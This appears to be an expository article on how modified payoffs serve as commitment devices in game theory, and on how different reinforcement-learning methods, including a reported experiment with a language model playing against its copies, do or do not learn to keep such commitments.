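# Learning to Commit to Modified Payoffs: How Trained Agents Differ from Fixed-Utility Choosers

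## How a change of payoffs can work as a commitment

In game theory, a commitment is a restriction on a player's later behaviour that holds even when breaking it would benefit the player at that moment. Players react to what they expect of one another, so a player who visibly cannot back out may draw a response that a free player could not, and may do better for having fewer options. One way to commit is to act on payoffs that differ from the ones the player ultimately cares about. Economists have studied this idea since the 1950s, mostly for people, firms and governments. It also applies to computer programs that learn from experience, since whoever trains such a program can choose what the training rewards.

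### The example

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that measures how much a player values an outcome. When the outcome depends on chance, players try to maximise their expected (average) payoff. In the game below, Row picks Up or Down and Column simultaneously picks Left or Right. Each cell lists Row's payoff first.

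| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 0 | 6, 1 |
| **Down** | 5, 5 | 4, 6 |

In *Strategic Choice of Preferences*, Wolpert, Jamison and colleagues use these numbers to introduce a model in which players adopt a "persona" before they play.

If Row plays Up, Column gets 1 from Right and 0 from Left. If Row plays Down, Column gets 6 from Right and 5 from Left. So Right is Column's best response (the action that maximises a player's payoff given what the others do) in both cases, which makes it a dominant action. Row has no dominant action, because Down is better against Left and Up is better against Right. But Row can work out that Column will play Right, so Row plays Up, and Row gets 6 and Column gets 1. Up/Right is the game's only Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each player, where each is a best response to the others.

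This is a poor result for Column, who would get 5 at Down/Left. Row would happily go Down if Row could count on Left.

A bonus of 2 on Column's payoff for Left, whatever Row does, makes Column act as if Up/Left were worth 2 and Down/Left were worth 7. These are its modified payoffs, and the numbers in the table remain its true payoffs. Left now beats Right by 1 in both rows. Row knows about the change, so it expects Left and plays Down. Column's true payoff is 5 rather than 7, because the bonus affects only how Column chooses. Any bonus above 1 would have the same effect. Subtracting 2 from the payoff for Right would also work, since only the difference between the two actions' payoffs affects Column's choice.

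### Committing to an act

Column could get the same 5 by committing directly to Left. When one player commits first and the other best-responds, the result is a Stackelberg outcome, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) explains that this requires that the first player cannot backtrack and that the second player sees the commitment before moving.

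Column can do better than committing to Left by committing to a mix of Left and Right. Suppose a device makes Column play Right with probability q and Left otherwise. Row then expects 6q from Up and 5(1 − q) + 4q = 5 − q from Down. Row will play Down as long as 5 − q is at least 6q, so q can be at most 5/7. When Row plays Down, Column expects 5(1 − q) + 6q = 5 + q, so Column does best at q = 5/7, with an expected payoff of about 5.71.

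This works only if Row knows the probability but not the result of the draw. Conitzer points out that this differs from randomly choosing an act and then committing to it, because the other player then sees the result. In this game, Row would see Right five times in seven and answer with Up each time, and Column would average only about 2.14.

When q is exactly 5/7, Row is indifferent between Up and Down, and if Row goes Up, Column's expected payoff drops from 5.71 to 0.71. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, prove that for almost all payoffs, the best commitment is either a single definite act that leaves the other player one best reply, or a mixture that is fragile in this way, because the other player has an equally good reply that hurts the committed player. Column can make Row strictly prefer Down by giving up a little expected payoff. With q at 0.7, Column gets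 5.7, but Row prefers Down by only 0.1, so a slightly careless Row could still go Up and lower Column's payoff by 5. A fair coin still gives Column 5.5 and widens Row's margin to 1.5. Choosing Left with certainty widens it to 5.

### Committing to a rule of response

So far, a locked-in act could have done everything the bonus did. The two work differently when Column moves second and sees what Row did. A payoff function determines what its holder will do in each circumstance, so a player who commits to one commits to a complete rule for how to respond.

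If Row moves first and Column acts on its true payoffs, Column answers both moves with Right, so Row goes Up and Column again gets 1. If the bonus of 2 is added only to Up/Left, Column answers Up with Left (2 against 1) and Down with Right (6 against 5). Row then gets 0 from Up and 4 from Down, so it goes Down. Column gets 6, its highest payoff in the table, without reaching the cell with the bonus. Column could not get that much by committing to an act, even a randomised one.

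The order of moves matters a lot. If both players move at once, the same one-cell bonus leads to an equilibrium in which Row plays Up half the time and Column plays Right with probability 5/7. Column's true payoff is then about 3.21, which is more than 1 but less than Column would get from a flat bonus on Left.

Setting the cases side by side shows where the gains come from.

| Column's commitment | Row's reply | Row's payoff | Column's true payoff |
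|---|---|---|---|
| None | Up | 6 | 1 |
| Left | Down | 5 | 5 |
| Left or Right by a fair coin | Down | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Right with probability 5/7 | Down | 4.29 | 5.71 |
| Left after Up, Right after Down (Row moves first) | Down | 4 | 6 |

Moving Row from Up to Down raises the joint total from 7 to 10. The total then stays at 10, so any further gain for Column comes out of Row's share. Row would rather that Column could not commit. By contrast, *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) uses the term "generalised trust game" for a game in which one player's commitment to a definite act leaves both players better off than any Nash equilibrium does. In zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, Conitzer explains that the best strategies to commit to are the same as the equilibrium strategies, so the power to commit gives no advantage.

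In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can bring about mutual cooperation by committing to a rule but not by committing to a single act. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) describes games in which each player may rule out some of its own actions before play, and notes that in the Prisoner's Dilemma no such one-sided commitment leads to mutual cooperation. If one player commits to cooperating, the other defects. But if one player moves second, and its modified payoffs make it prefer to match the first player's move, the first player has a reason to cooperate.

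### The commitment problem

This assumes that Column cannot go back on its commitment. Suppose instead that it can, and that Row has already played Down. Column can no longer affect Row's move, and it gets 5 from Left or 6 from Right. A fixed-utility chooser is an agent that at each decision picks the act with the highest expected value under one unchanging utility function. If that function consists of Column's true payoffs, the agent plays Right. Row can foresee this, so it plays Up instead, and Column again gets 1.

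Saying "I will play Left" does not help Column. As Conitzer points out about a similar game, the speaker would always have an incentive to back out, and the listener knows it. Column needs a commitment device, which is anything outside the agent's momentary choice that enforces a commitment, such as a contract or a fixed program.

Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) gave the classic account of this kind of commitment. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000 for the house. At any price above $16,000, the buyer would gain less than $4,000 from the purchase and lose $5,000 on the bet, so they would do better to walk away. The seller can see this, and does best to accept $16,000. The buyer has profited by visibly changing their own incentives.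 The commitment is vulnerable because the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet.

Schelling (1980) states the idea generally in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. To commit, threaten or promise is to visibly and irreversibly reduce some of one's own payoffs. The reduction must be larger than what the player would gain by going back on its word. Column would gain 1, so a penalty of 2 on Right is enough.

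In this account, a threat commits a player to an action it would not want to take, before or after the event, and a successful threat never has to be carried out. When Row moves first, Left in reply to Up is a threat, because it lowers Column's payoff by 1 and Row's by 6. A promise commits a player to something the other side wants, and players need promises wherever an agreement leaves someone an incentive to cheat. Left in reply to Down is a promise. The flat bonus on Left creates both commitments. In this game the threat alone is enough, but the promise alone is useless because Row would still get 6 by playing Up. Schelling also gives a game in which a threat fails unless a promise comes with it. Being unable to promise can hurt both sides, as when Schelling's kidnapper would like to release a prisoner but the prisoner has no convincing way to guarantee silence.

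Being known as perfectly rational can therefore be a handicap. Schelling remarks that a man who threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. A broken hearing aid or assets tied up by a court can protect a sane person from extortion just as well, because they too remove the ability to give in.

A player can also commit by handing the decision to someone with different payoffs, while its own true payoffs stay the same. In one of Schelling's examples, a player who would get 1 by deciding for itself irrevocably gives its move to a third party with its own stake in the outcome. The third party will not yield, so the opponent gives way. The original player then gets 5, or 3 if it has to fund the third party's stake.

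### Agents that learn

People set up Schelling's devices deliberately, usually after working out what the other side will do. A learning agent can acquire its behaviour with much less foresight. Its policy is the rule, learned or given, that maps its observations to the probabilities of its actions. After acting, it receives a reward, a number that serves as a payoff during training. A policy update then adjusts the rule, typically to make actions with higher rewards more probable.

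*Game Manipulators* (Ramírez, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2023) describes one widely studied method, the multiplicative weights algorithm. Every action starts with a weight of 1. In each round, the agent picks an action with probability proportional to its weight and observes the payoff each action would have given. It then multiplies each weight by 1 + η times that action's payoff, where η is a small number that sets the speed of learning.

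Suppose Column learns this way from its true payoffs, with η at 0.1. If Row plays Down in the first round, the weight of Left rises to 1.5 and the weight of Right to 1.6, so the probability of Right rises from 50% to about 51.6%. If Row plays Up instead, the probability of Right rises to about 52.4%. It keeps rising every round, whatever Row does, and eventually Column plays Right nearly all the time. If Row learns by the same method, it will then drift to Up. The two learners reach the Nash equilibrium, where Column gets a payoff of 1, without either reasoning about the other.

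Algorithms of this family produce regret-minimising agents, whose average payoff approaches that of the best single action in hindsight. This comparison holds the other player's moves fixed. Suppose Column has played Left for 100 rounds and Row has answered with Down every time. Column has earned 500, but Right would have earned 600 against the same moves, so Column's regret is 100 and the algorithm pushes it towards Right. The calculation leaves out that Row was playing Down because Column was playing Left.

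When the reward includes a bonus of 2 for Left, the same algorithm produces the opposite result. After Row plays Down, the weights become 1.7 for Left and 1.6 for Right. After Row plays Up, they become 1.2 for Left and 1.1 for Right. Column learns to play Left, and if Row is also learning, it comes to play Down.

### Three places to put the bonus

"Modified payoffs" can therefore mean several things, depending on where the bonus sits.

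The change of payoffs may be made in the reward used in training. Suppose a programmer adds 2 to the reward for Left, and by the end of training the policy gives Left a high probability. The policy need not contain any record of the bonus, or of payoffs at all. The behaviour persists because training has stopped, and a new round of training on the true payoffs could undo it. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021) studies a similar arrangement, in which owners choose what parameters to enter into the regret-minimising agents that play for them.

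The bonus may instead be part of the values that the agent uses when it acts. For example, a program might look up a table of payoffs before each move and pick the action with the highest expected value. If the table includes the bonus, the program loses nothing by playing Left after Row has gone Down, since the table values Left at 7 and the alternative at 6. The program is a fixed-utility chooser whose utility function differs from its owner's true payoffs. It can also handle positions that it never met in training, provided the table covers them. The commitment lasts only while the table keeps the bonus, so anyone who can edit the table can remove it.

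Finally, the bonus may be part of the game's enforced payoffs, so that somebody actually pays Column for Left or fines it for Right. Column's aims can stay the same. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025) describes such games, in which each player publicly binds itself before play to pay others, or to burn some of its own payoff, if certain outcomes occur. If Column binds itself to burn 2 whenever it plays Right, it will play Left and never burn anything.

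A player can also use enforced payments to influence the other player. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (2024) studies a leader who commits to an act, or a mixture of acts, and also to payments that depend on the outcome. In the running example, Column could keep playing Right and promise Row slightly more than 2 for going Down. Row would then prefer Down, which would give a little over 6, to Up, which would give 6, and Column would keep just under 4. An offer of money can even serve as a threat. In one game that Ramírez and colleagues analyse, Row and Column each get 10 in equilibrium. Column then commits to paying Row 2 every time Row plays Top, unless Row hands over 3. The payments would leave Row worse off, because they shift the equilibrium to one in which Row gets 6, so Row does better to hand over the 3 and keep 7.

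These three cases require different things of the agent. When an outside party enforces the modified payoffs, the agent only has to choose the best action at the moment it acts. An agent that consults modified values chooses in the same way, but something has to keep those values in place. In the hardest case, the agent has no contract and no bonus in the game it is playing, Row has already gone Down, and the agent's owner gets 6 from Right and 5 from Left. A fixed-utility chooser with the owner's true payoffs plays Right. Can training produce an agent that plays Left there reliably enough for Row to go Down in the first place?

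## How learning differs from choice with a fixed utility function

Once Row has gone Down, Column gives up 1 by playing Left and can gain nothing in return. Philosophers have asked whether a rational person could act like this. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* presents a dilemma. If the agent prefers the option it has committed to, the commitment seems redundant, since the agent would choose that option anyway. If it prefers something else, keeping the commitment seems irrational. Yet agents who never restrain themselves miss out on some benefits, such as those of mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

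### Replies to the dilemma

One reply is to use a commitment device, so that the agent has no reason to back out when the moment comes. Andreou points out that a suitable device may be hard to find, and that a procrastinator can also put off setting one up.

Other philosophers defend resoluteness, or sticking to a plan even when it conflicts with one's preferences at the time. Some argue that it can be rational not to reopen a settled question. Others evaluate ways of deliberating instead of single acts, since an agent may do better with a way of deliberating that sometimes leads it to act against its preferences than with one that never does. Andreou notes that if rational agents can be resolute, paying for a commitment device may be needlessly roundabout.

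David Gauthier applied a similar idea to dealings between people in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). Gauthier's "constrained maximiser" keeps its side of a bargain with partners it expects to do the same, even when it would gain more by cheating. People with this disposition can do better than people who always choose the best act available, because they get offers of cooperation that the others do not. This works only if partners can tell who has the disposition.

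A critic can object that a good disposition may still recommend a bad act. Once Row has gone Down, Column could play Right just this once and lose nothing. The defender answers that an agent who would do so lacks the disposition, and that Row would not have gone Down if Row could tell. Both sides have the payoffs right, but the critic evaluates an act while holding Row's move fixed, whereas the defender evaluates a rule together with Row's response to it. Andreou suggests that philosophers may have exaggerated this contrast, because acts and ways of deliberating get the same verdict if we evaluate both as wholes or both as they unfold over time.

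An agent can also choose between policies directly. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes an "ex ante" standard, under which an agent should do what it would have wanted to commit to before it faced the decision. By that standard, Column should play Left.

Someone can train an agent without settling which of these views is right. Training makes some behaviour more probable, and which behaviour depends on what the algorithm compares. It may compare acts while holding everyone's responses fixed, as the critic does, or it may compare whole policies together with the responses each one produces.

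### An agent that ties its own hands

An agent can have a use for commitment even when there is no other player, if it expects to give in to a temptation later. People and animals value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it, and a hyperbolic formula fits their choices fairly well:

V = A / (1 + kD)

Here A is the size of the reward, D is the delay, and k sets how steeply the value V falls. In this example, k = 1 and D is measured in days. The agent can choose a reward of 10, or a reward of 20 that arrives three days later.

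| Days until the smaller reward | Value of the 10 | Value of the 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 1.43 |

When the smaller reward is available at once, the agent takes it. Ten days earlier, it would rather wait for the larger one. If it foresees that it will take the smaller reward, leaving both options open is worth 0.91 to it. Removing the smaller reward raises this to 1.43, so the agent gains from having fewer options even though nobody else is involved.

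An exponential discounter multiplies a reward's value by a fixed factor for each day of delay. With a factor of 0.7, the agent prefers a reward of 10 now to 20 in three days, which is worth 6.86 now. Ten days earlier, the two rewards are worth 0.28 and 0.19, so the agent's preference is the same. With a factor of 0.9, it prefers the 20 at both times. An exponential discounter's earlier and later preferences always agree, so it never needs to protect one from the other. Standard reinforcement learning, which is learning from rewards by trial and error, discounts exponentially.

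*A reinforcement learning model of precommitment in decision making* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2010) describes experiments from the 1970s in which pigeons learned to choose between a small early reward and a larger later one. The experimenters then let the pigeons switch off the early option in advance. Some pigeons that normally took the early reward did switch it off, and they were more willing to do so when the delay before the choice was longer.

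Kurth-Nelson and Redish tested whether four learning models of hyperbolic discounting would behave the same way. In all four, the agent learns a value for each state (each situation it can be in) and corrects that value when what follows is better or worse than expected. The simulated agent began at a point where it could keep both rewards available or move to a state that offered only the larger one. The same delay followed either choice.

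Only one of the models precommitted. In the other three, an agent that preferred the early reward also always preferred to keep the choice open. The value of the open choice is the average of the two rewards' values, weighted by how often the agent picks each. So if the early reward has the higher value, the open choice is worth more than the larger reward alone. These three models store one value per state, and the delay before the choice shrinks both values without changing their order.

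The model that precommitted consists of many small learners, which Kurth-Nelson and Redish call μAgents. Each discounts exponentially at its own rate, and the agent acts on the average of their valuations. Suppose there are two learners, with daily discount factors of 0.2 and 0.9. Both value an immediate reward of 10 at 10. They value a reward of 20 in three days at 0.16 and 14.58, which averages 7.37, so the agent takes the 10. Ten days earlier, the impatient learner values both rewards at almost nothing, while the patient one values them at 3.49 and 5.08. The averages are then 1.74 and 2.54, so the agent would remove the early option. The agent's preference reverses, though neither learner's does, because the patient learner contributes nearly all of the average at long delays.

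Kurth-Nelson and Redish used an agent with 1,000 learners and offered it a reward of 10 after one time step or 50 after fifty steps. The agent chose the early reward over the later one by 5.2 to 1. When it could remove the early reward 100 steps in advance, it chose to do so by 2.3 to 1. This preference for removing the early reward depended on fine details of the discount curve. In a further test, it disappeared with 100 learners instead of 1,000 and returned when they raised the slowest discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999.

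These agents learned to use a commitment device but not to resist temptation, and they still usually took the early reward when they had the choice. Column's problem is also different, because its preferences do not change over time. It prefers 6 to 5 both before and after Row moves. It needs Row to expect Left, and a different discount curve would not help with that.

### When the environment responds to the policy

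Row's move depends on what Row expects of Column, and so on Column's policy. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, give the example of a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, so they treat it the same every day, and the data may favour careful driving. But once many such cars are on the road, people learn that they are always careful and start to cut them off. The experiment missed this effect of having a careful policy because it measured only the effect of careful acts.

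In Parfit's hitchhiker, a thought experiment named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, a traveller is stranded in the desert. A driver offers a lift to the city in return for payment on arrival, but only if the driver expects the traveller to pay. Once they reach the city, the traveller has nothing to gain by paying. A fixed-utility chooser that cares only about its own payoff would keep the money, so a driver who can predict this leaves it in the desert.

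The following numbers are an illustration. Rescue is worth 100 and payment costs 10. The agent's policy pays with probability p, and the driver, who can read the policy, rescues the agent with the same probability. The expected return is therefore

p × (100 − 10p) = 100p − 10p²

The slope of this curve is 100 − 20p, which is at least 80 for every p from 0 to 1, so paying more often always raises the return. A search over whole policies might try p = 0.5 and get 47.5, then try p = 0.6 and get 56.4. If it keeps moving in the direction that raises the return, it ends at p = 1 with a return of 90. The resulting agent acts as if paying were worth more than 10 to it, even though no one added a bonus to the reward.

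A standard policy-gradient method learns the opposite. It adjusts a policy in small steps, making an action more probable if it led to more reward than the alternatives. The agent acts only in the city, where its total reward is 90 if it pays and 100 if it does not. Paying is worse by 10, and the agent reaches the city with probability p, so the estimated slope of expected reward with respect to the probability of paying is −10p.

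Suppose p starts at 0.9, which gives an expected return of 81.9. If each update adds 0.01 times the estimated slope to p, it cuts p by 10%. After 20 updates, p is about 0.11 and the return is about 10.8. Every update would have improved the return if the driver had kept rescuing the agent at the same rate.

The true slope and the estimated one differ by 100 − 10p, which is the gain from a higher chance of rescue. The standard method leaves out this gain because its derivation assumes that the environment's probabilities do not depend on the policy. The method can credit a reward only to actions that the agent took, and the agent took no action before the driver decided.

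### Ratifiable policies

Bell and colleagues proved a general result about value-based learners, which estimate how much reward will follow each action in each state and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. The result applies to these learners in "Newcomblike decision processes", where rewards and next states can depend directly on the agent's policy as well as on its actions.

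The name comes from Newcomb's problem. An agent can take only an opaque box ("one-boxing") or both that box and a transparent box containing a small sum ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already put a large sum in the opaque box if it expected the agent to one-box. In Bell and colleagues' version, the large sum is 10 and the small sum is 5. The predictor reads the agent's policy and fills the opaque box with probability p, the agent's probability of one-boxing.

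One-boxing then gives 10p on average, and two-boxing gives 10p + 5. A learner that one-boxes 90% of the time gets 9 on average when it one-boxes and 14 when it two-boxes, so it shifts towards two-boxing. The gap stays at 5 however far the learner shifts. But the policy's overall expected reward is 5 + 5p, so as p falls to 0 the learner ends up with 5, half of what it would get at p = 1.

A policy is ratifiable if it chooses only actions that are optimal given that the agent has that policy. Always two-boxing is ratifiable, unlike always one-boxing. Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner converges to a policy, that policy must be ratifiable in every state that the agent keeps visiting. They assume that the agent eventually chooses the action with the highest estimated value nearly all the time, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy converges. The proof idea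 is that if the final policy used an inferior action, the agent would accurately estimate another action to be better and move away from the policy.

This answers the question about Column for a large class of learners. If Column's policy settled on Left and Row answered with Down, accurate estimates would favour Right, so the policy could not last. With the bonus of 2 for Left, the estimates favour Left instead, which makes Left ratifiable and means the learner can converge to it. In Newcomb's problem, any bonus above 5 for one-boxing would have the same effect.

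A ratifiable policy can be the best one available. In Death in Damascus, an agent must choose between two cities, and Death goes to the city where it expects to find the agent. Choosing each city half the time is the only ratifiable policy and also the best one. In a coordination game where an agent plays against its own policy, the players get 2 each if both choose action *a*, 1 each if both choose *b*, and nothing if they differ. Always choosing *a* and always choosing *b* are both ratifiable, so a learner could settle on *b*, the worse convention. The learner is certain to miss the best policy only if that policy includes an action that is inferior given the policy, as it does for Column and the hitchhiker.

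The theorem also requires exploration, meaning that the agent keeps trying actions that currently look worse. If an agent one-boxes from the start and rarely tries two-boxing, its estimate of two-boxing's value may stay too low. Without continued exploration, Bell and colleagues prove only that all the actions the policy takes must be equally good. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this condition, including one that always one-boxes. An agent could therefore keep a commitment because it never learns that breaking it would bring more reward. Such a commitment is fragile, since a few trials of the other action could end it.

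### Learners that never settle

Bell and colleagues prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if the environment responds continuously (without sudden jumps) to the agent's policy. But the learner may never reach one. In Death in Damascus, an agent that always picks the city with the higher estimated value, apart from occasional exploration, cannot settle on an even mixture, so its policy has to keep changing.

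A softmax learner can do better because it gives every action some probability, and gives more to actions with higher estimated value. A "temperature" controls how evenly it spreads its choices. Bell and colleagues tested a softmax learner on a version of Death in Damascus in which the only ratifiable policy chooses one city two-thirds of the time. The learner converged reliably if they lowered the temperature slowly enough.

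Bell and colleagues also constructed a case, the Repellor Problem, where even this fails. It has three actions, and the only ratifiable policy gives each the same probability. When the learner comes close to that policy, the rewards push it away. They prove that, with probability 1, such a learner never converges. They conjecture the same for a more familiar game, rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that uses the agent's own policy, where a win is worth 1 and a loss is worth −10. In their simulations, one type of learner switched between the three actions in cycles that kept getting longer.

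A learner that keeps cycling has no use as a committed player, since other players need a fairly stable policy to respond to.

### Putting the missing effect back

Research on "performative" reinforcement learning studies the same problem in different terms. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022) call a policy performatively stable if it is optimal in the environment it brings about. This property is close to ratifiability. A performatively optimal policy earns the most when its effect on the environment is taken into account.

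Their simplest example has only two actions. With one choice of their parameters, if the agent picks action *a* with probability θ, the payoff is 0.5 − 0.2θ for *a* and 0.5 + 0.2θ for *b*. Action *b* is better whenever θ is above 0, so the stable policy always picks *b* and earns 0.5. A policy that picks *a* a quarter of the time earns 0.525, because picking *a* sometimes raises the payoff of *b* by enough to outweigh the lower payoff of *a*.

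Mandal and colleagues study repeated retraining, where the developer deploys a policy, collects data from the changed environment, then finds and deploys the best policy for that environment. They prove that this process converges to a stable policy for a suitably adjusted objective if the environment does not react too strongly. For the hitchhiker, the first round of retraining would make the outcome worse. If the first policy always pays, the driver always rescues the hitchhiker. The best policy when rescue is guaranteed is to keep the money, but once the developer deploys that policy, the driver no longer stops.

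More recent algorithms aim for the optimal policy. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the slope of the whole return by comparing the results of slightly different policies, much as in the search over p. They prove that their method reaches the optimum efficiently if the environment responds smoothly, every policy visits every state often enough, and a term rewarding randomness in the policy outweighs the environment's reaction. Simple commitment games can violate these conditions. An agent that never pays never reaches the city, so some policies never visit some states. Row does not respond smoothly, because it switches abruptly from Down to Up when Column plays Right more than five times in seven. The search may still work in such games, but the proof does not cover them.

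Basu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Policy Gradient*, instead correct the formula for the gradient. They add one term for the policy's effect on rewards and another for its effect on which states follow. In the hitchhiker example, the second term supplies exactly the missing 100 − 10p. Calculating these terms requires an estimate of how the environment depends on the learner's policy, which ordinary policy-gradient methods don't need. In experiments, their algorithm earned considerably more reward than methods that aim for stability. Their guarantee is much looser than Chen and Huang's because it allows a gap of about the same order as the largest possible total reward.

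Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, examines environments that may react abruptly to the learner's policy, as other players often do. Such an environment may have no single stable policy, so Mandal lets the learner draw a policy at random from a collection before each episode. Learning can then always reach a weak, local form of stability, but in some environments no collection is fully stable. Both definitions of stability evaluate an alternative policy in the environment that the current policies have produced. They leave out how the environment would respond to the alternative, and commitment is valuable because of that response.

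An agent can also compare whole policies when it makes its decision. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that consider a set of possible models of the world and choose the policy with the best worst-case result. One was tested on a version of Newcomb's problem where the transparent box holds 1 and the opaque box holds 10 if the predictor predicts one-boxing. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, a predictor with accuracy α predicts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The expected return then changes with p at a rate of 10(2α − 1) − 1 = 20α − 11, so one-boxing is better when the accuracy is above 0.55. The agent consistently chose the better policy on both sides of that threshold.

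Aryal and colleagues' agent chose a policy without learning it. They note that the agent had nothing to learn, because they gave it all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. In a separate test, their agents did learn about the rewards and dangers of two options, but the environment in that test did not respond to the policy.

An agent that evaluates single acts can still behave as if it had committed, if it has unusual beliefs about where it is. Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best expected consequences, counting only what the act causes. In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, one box holds $1,000 and the other holds either $1,000,000 or nothing, so the theory recommends taking both. But suppose the predictor works by simulating the agent, and the agent thinks it has an even chance of being the simulation. One-boxing in the simulation causes the predictor to put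 $1,000,000 in the second box. Cooper and colleagues calculate that one-boxing is then worth $499,500 more than two-boxing on average.

The same reasoning applies to the hitchhiker. Suppose the agent expects to pay and cannot tell the real city from the driver's simulation of it. Paying gains 90 if the agent is in the simulation, because it secures the ride, and costs 10 if the agent is in the real city. If both are equally likely, paying is better by 40 on average. The agent is still a fixed-utility chooser with its true payoffs, and only its beliefs have changed.

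Cooper and colleagues prove that beliefs of this kind can make the ex ante best policy acceptable to causal decision theory in many problems where the environment responds smoothly. Worse policies may also be acceptable, and in some problems where it responds abruptly, no reasonable beliefs of this kind always work.

### Training a language model against its copies

Language models can write out their reasoning before they act, so they can consider the consequences of their own policy, but training may still reward individual acts. A forum post, *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, reports an experiment in which Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2.6 played the Prisoner's Dilemma against copies of itself. Each copy got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 2 points and the other lost 1.

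If every copy cooperates with probability p, the average score is p, so the best policy is to always cooperate. The experimenters, however, sampled answers to the same prompt in groups of 16 and scored each answer by its average result against the other 15. They reinforced each answer according to how far its score was above or below the group's average.

Suppose eight of the 16 answers cooperate. Each cooperator meets seven other cooperators and eight defectors, and scores about −0.07. Each defector meets eight cooperators and seven other defectors, and scores about 1.07. The group's average is 0.5, so training makes defection more likely. This happens in every mixed group. When all 16 answers are the same, every score equals the average and training doesn't change the model. Training therefore doesn't reinforce cooperation in a group that always cooperates, even though that group scores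 higher than one that always defects.

In one prompt, two copies of the model ran market stalls, and each had to hold or cut its prices. Early in training, the model noted that both copies would reason alike and chose to hold. The experimenters trained it for 70 steps, until the results stopped changing. Afterwards it was 3.4 times as likely as before to name causal decision theory as the correct theory. On a benchmark of 130 questions about decision theory, about a third of the answers that had agreed only with evidential decision theory now agreed only with causal decision theory. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news about the outcome, so it favours cooperating with a copy. When the experimenters asked whether cooperating with a twin was irrational, the model answered yes in 18 of 20 samples, up from none before training.

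The experimenters designed this setup to produce the effect with few resources, and they think it very unlikely that developers train real products this way. They do not know how strong the effect would be in ordinary training with several agents. Still, the result is evidence that rewarding single acts can change the principles a model endorses as well as its choices in the game.

Who assigns the rewards can affect what an agent learns. Oesterheld (2019) studied agents that try to maximise a score from an overseer, who bases the score on the expected value of the agent's choice. Whether the agent's or the overseer's decision theory describes the agent's behaviour depends on the situation. If an overseer had scored each of Kimi's answers by how well the copies would do if they all gave that answer, cooperation would have scored 1 and defection 0, and the same learning method would have favoured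 cooperation.

### Which learners keep the commitment

The numbers in the hitchhiker example show what the main kinds of training lead to. In each case below, the driver responds to the agent's current policy, and the return is measured in true payoffs.

| Training | Probability of paying | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards single acts by their true payoffs | Falls towards 0 | Falls towards 0 |
| Rewards single acts, with a bonus above 10 for paying | Rises towards 1 if it starts above 0 | Approaches 90 |
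| Compares whole policies by their true payoffs | Rises to 1 | 90 |
| Stops while the agent pays 90% of the time | Stays at 0.9 | 81.9 |

Learners rewarded for single acts according to their true payoffs fail in the same way as the fixed-utility chooser, because the driver's decision never counts as a consequence of the agent's act. This happens without any reasoning about whether to pay. A search over whole policies can produce the effect of precommitment without a commitment device or any change to the payoffs. The bonus achieves the same result with an ordinary learning method, but someone has to know which act to reward. It also works slowly at first if the agent seldom pays, because the agent then seldom reaches the city. An agent that never pays gets no training there.

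An agent that learned to pay through a search over whole policies will still start to unlearn paying if a developer trains it further on single acts, with true payoffs and some exploration. This happens because the estimated slope at p = 1 is −10.

The result of comparing whole policies also depends on how quickly the driver responds. Suppose the driver relies on an old reputation and rescues the agent 80% of the time, whatever policy the agent is trying. The return is then 0.8 × (100 − 10p), which falls by 8 as p goes from 0 to 1. A search over whole policies would then favor not paying, as the method that rewards single acts does. It can find the value of a commitment only if each trial lasts long enough for others to notice the new policy and respond.

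## Learning which preferences to adopt

In two-timescale models, other players have time to respond to a commitment. During a game, every player's preferences stay fixed, and the players reach an equilibrium of the game that those preferences define. The preferences change slowly, from game to game, and those that bring higher true payoffs become more common.

In the running example, a slow process that adjusted Column's bonus for Left would favour a bonus of 2, because it would compare Column's true payoffs after Row had responded. Column's true payoff is then 5 with the bonus and 1 without it.

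Economists usually treat the slow process as natural selection in a population. Wolpert and colleagues treat it as learning by one individual over a lifetime, which is closer to how a trained agent gets its behaviour.

### Natural selection over preferences

In most evolutionary game theory, individuals inherit a strategy and play it. In 1992, the economists Güth and Yaari proposed that individuals instead inherit preferences and choose whatever strategy best suits those preferences. Their example, recounted in Alger and Weibull's *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* (2018), was a simple game in which the players knew each other's preferences and a taste for reciprocity was stable. Güth and Kliemt named the method in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach* (1998). Selection is indirect because individuals act on their preferences rather than aiming at evolutionary success, but their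 success depends on the resulting choices.

Theorists test whether some preferences are stable by imagining a population in which everyone has them, then adding a small share of "mutants" with different preferences. The original preferences are evolutionarily stable if their holders earn more on average than any kind of mutant, as long as the mutants are rare enough.

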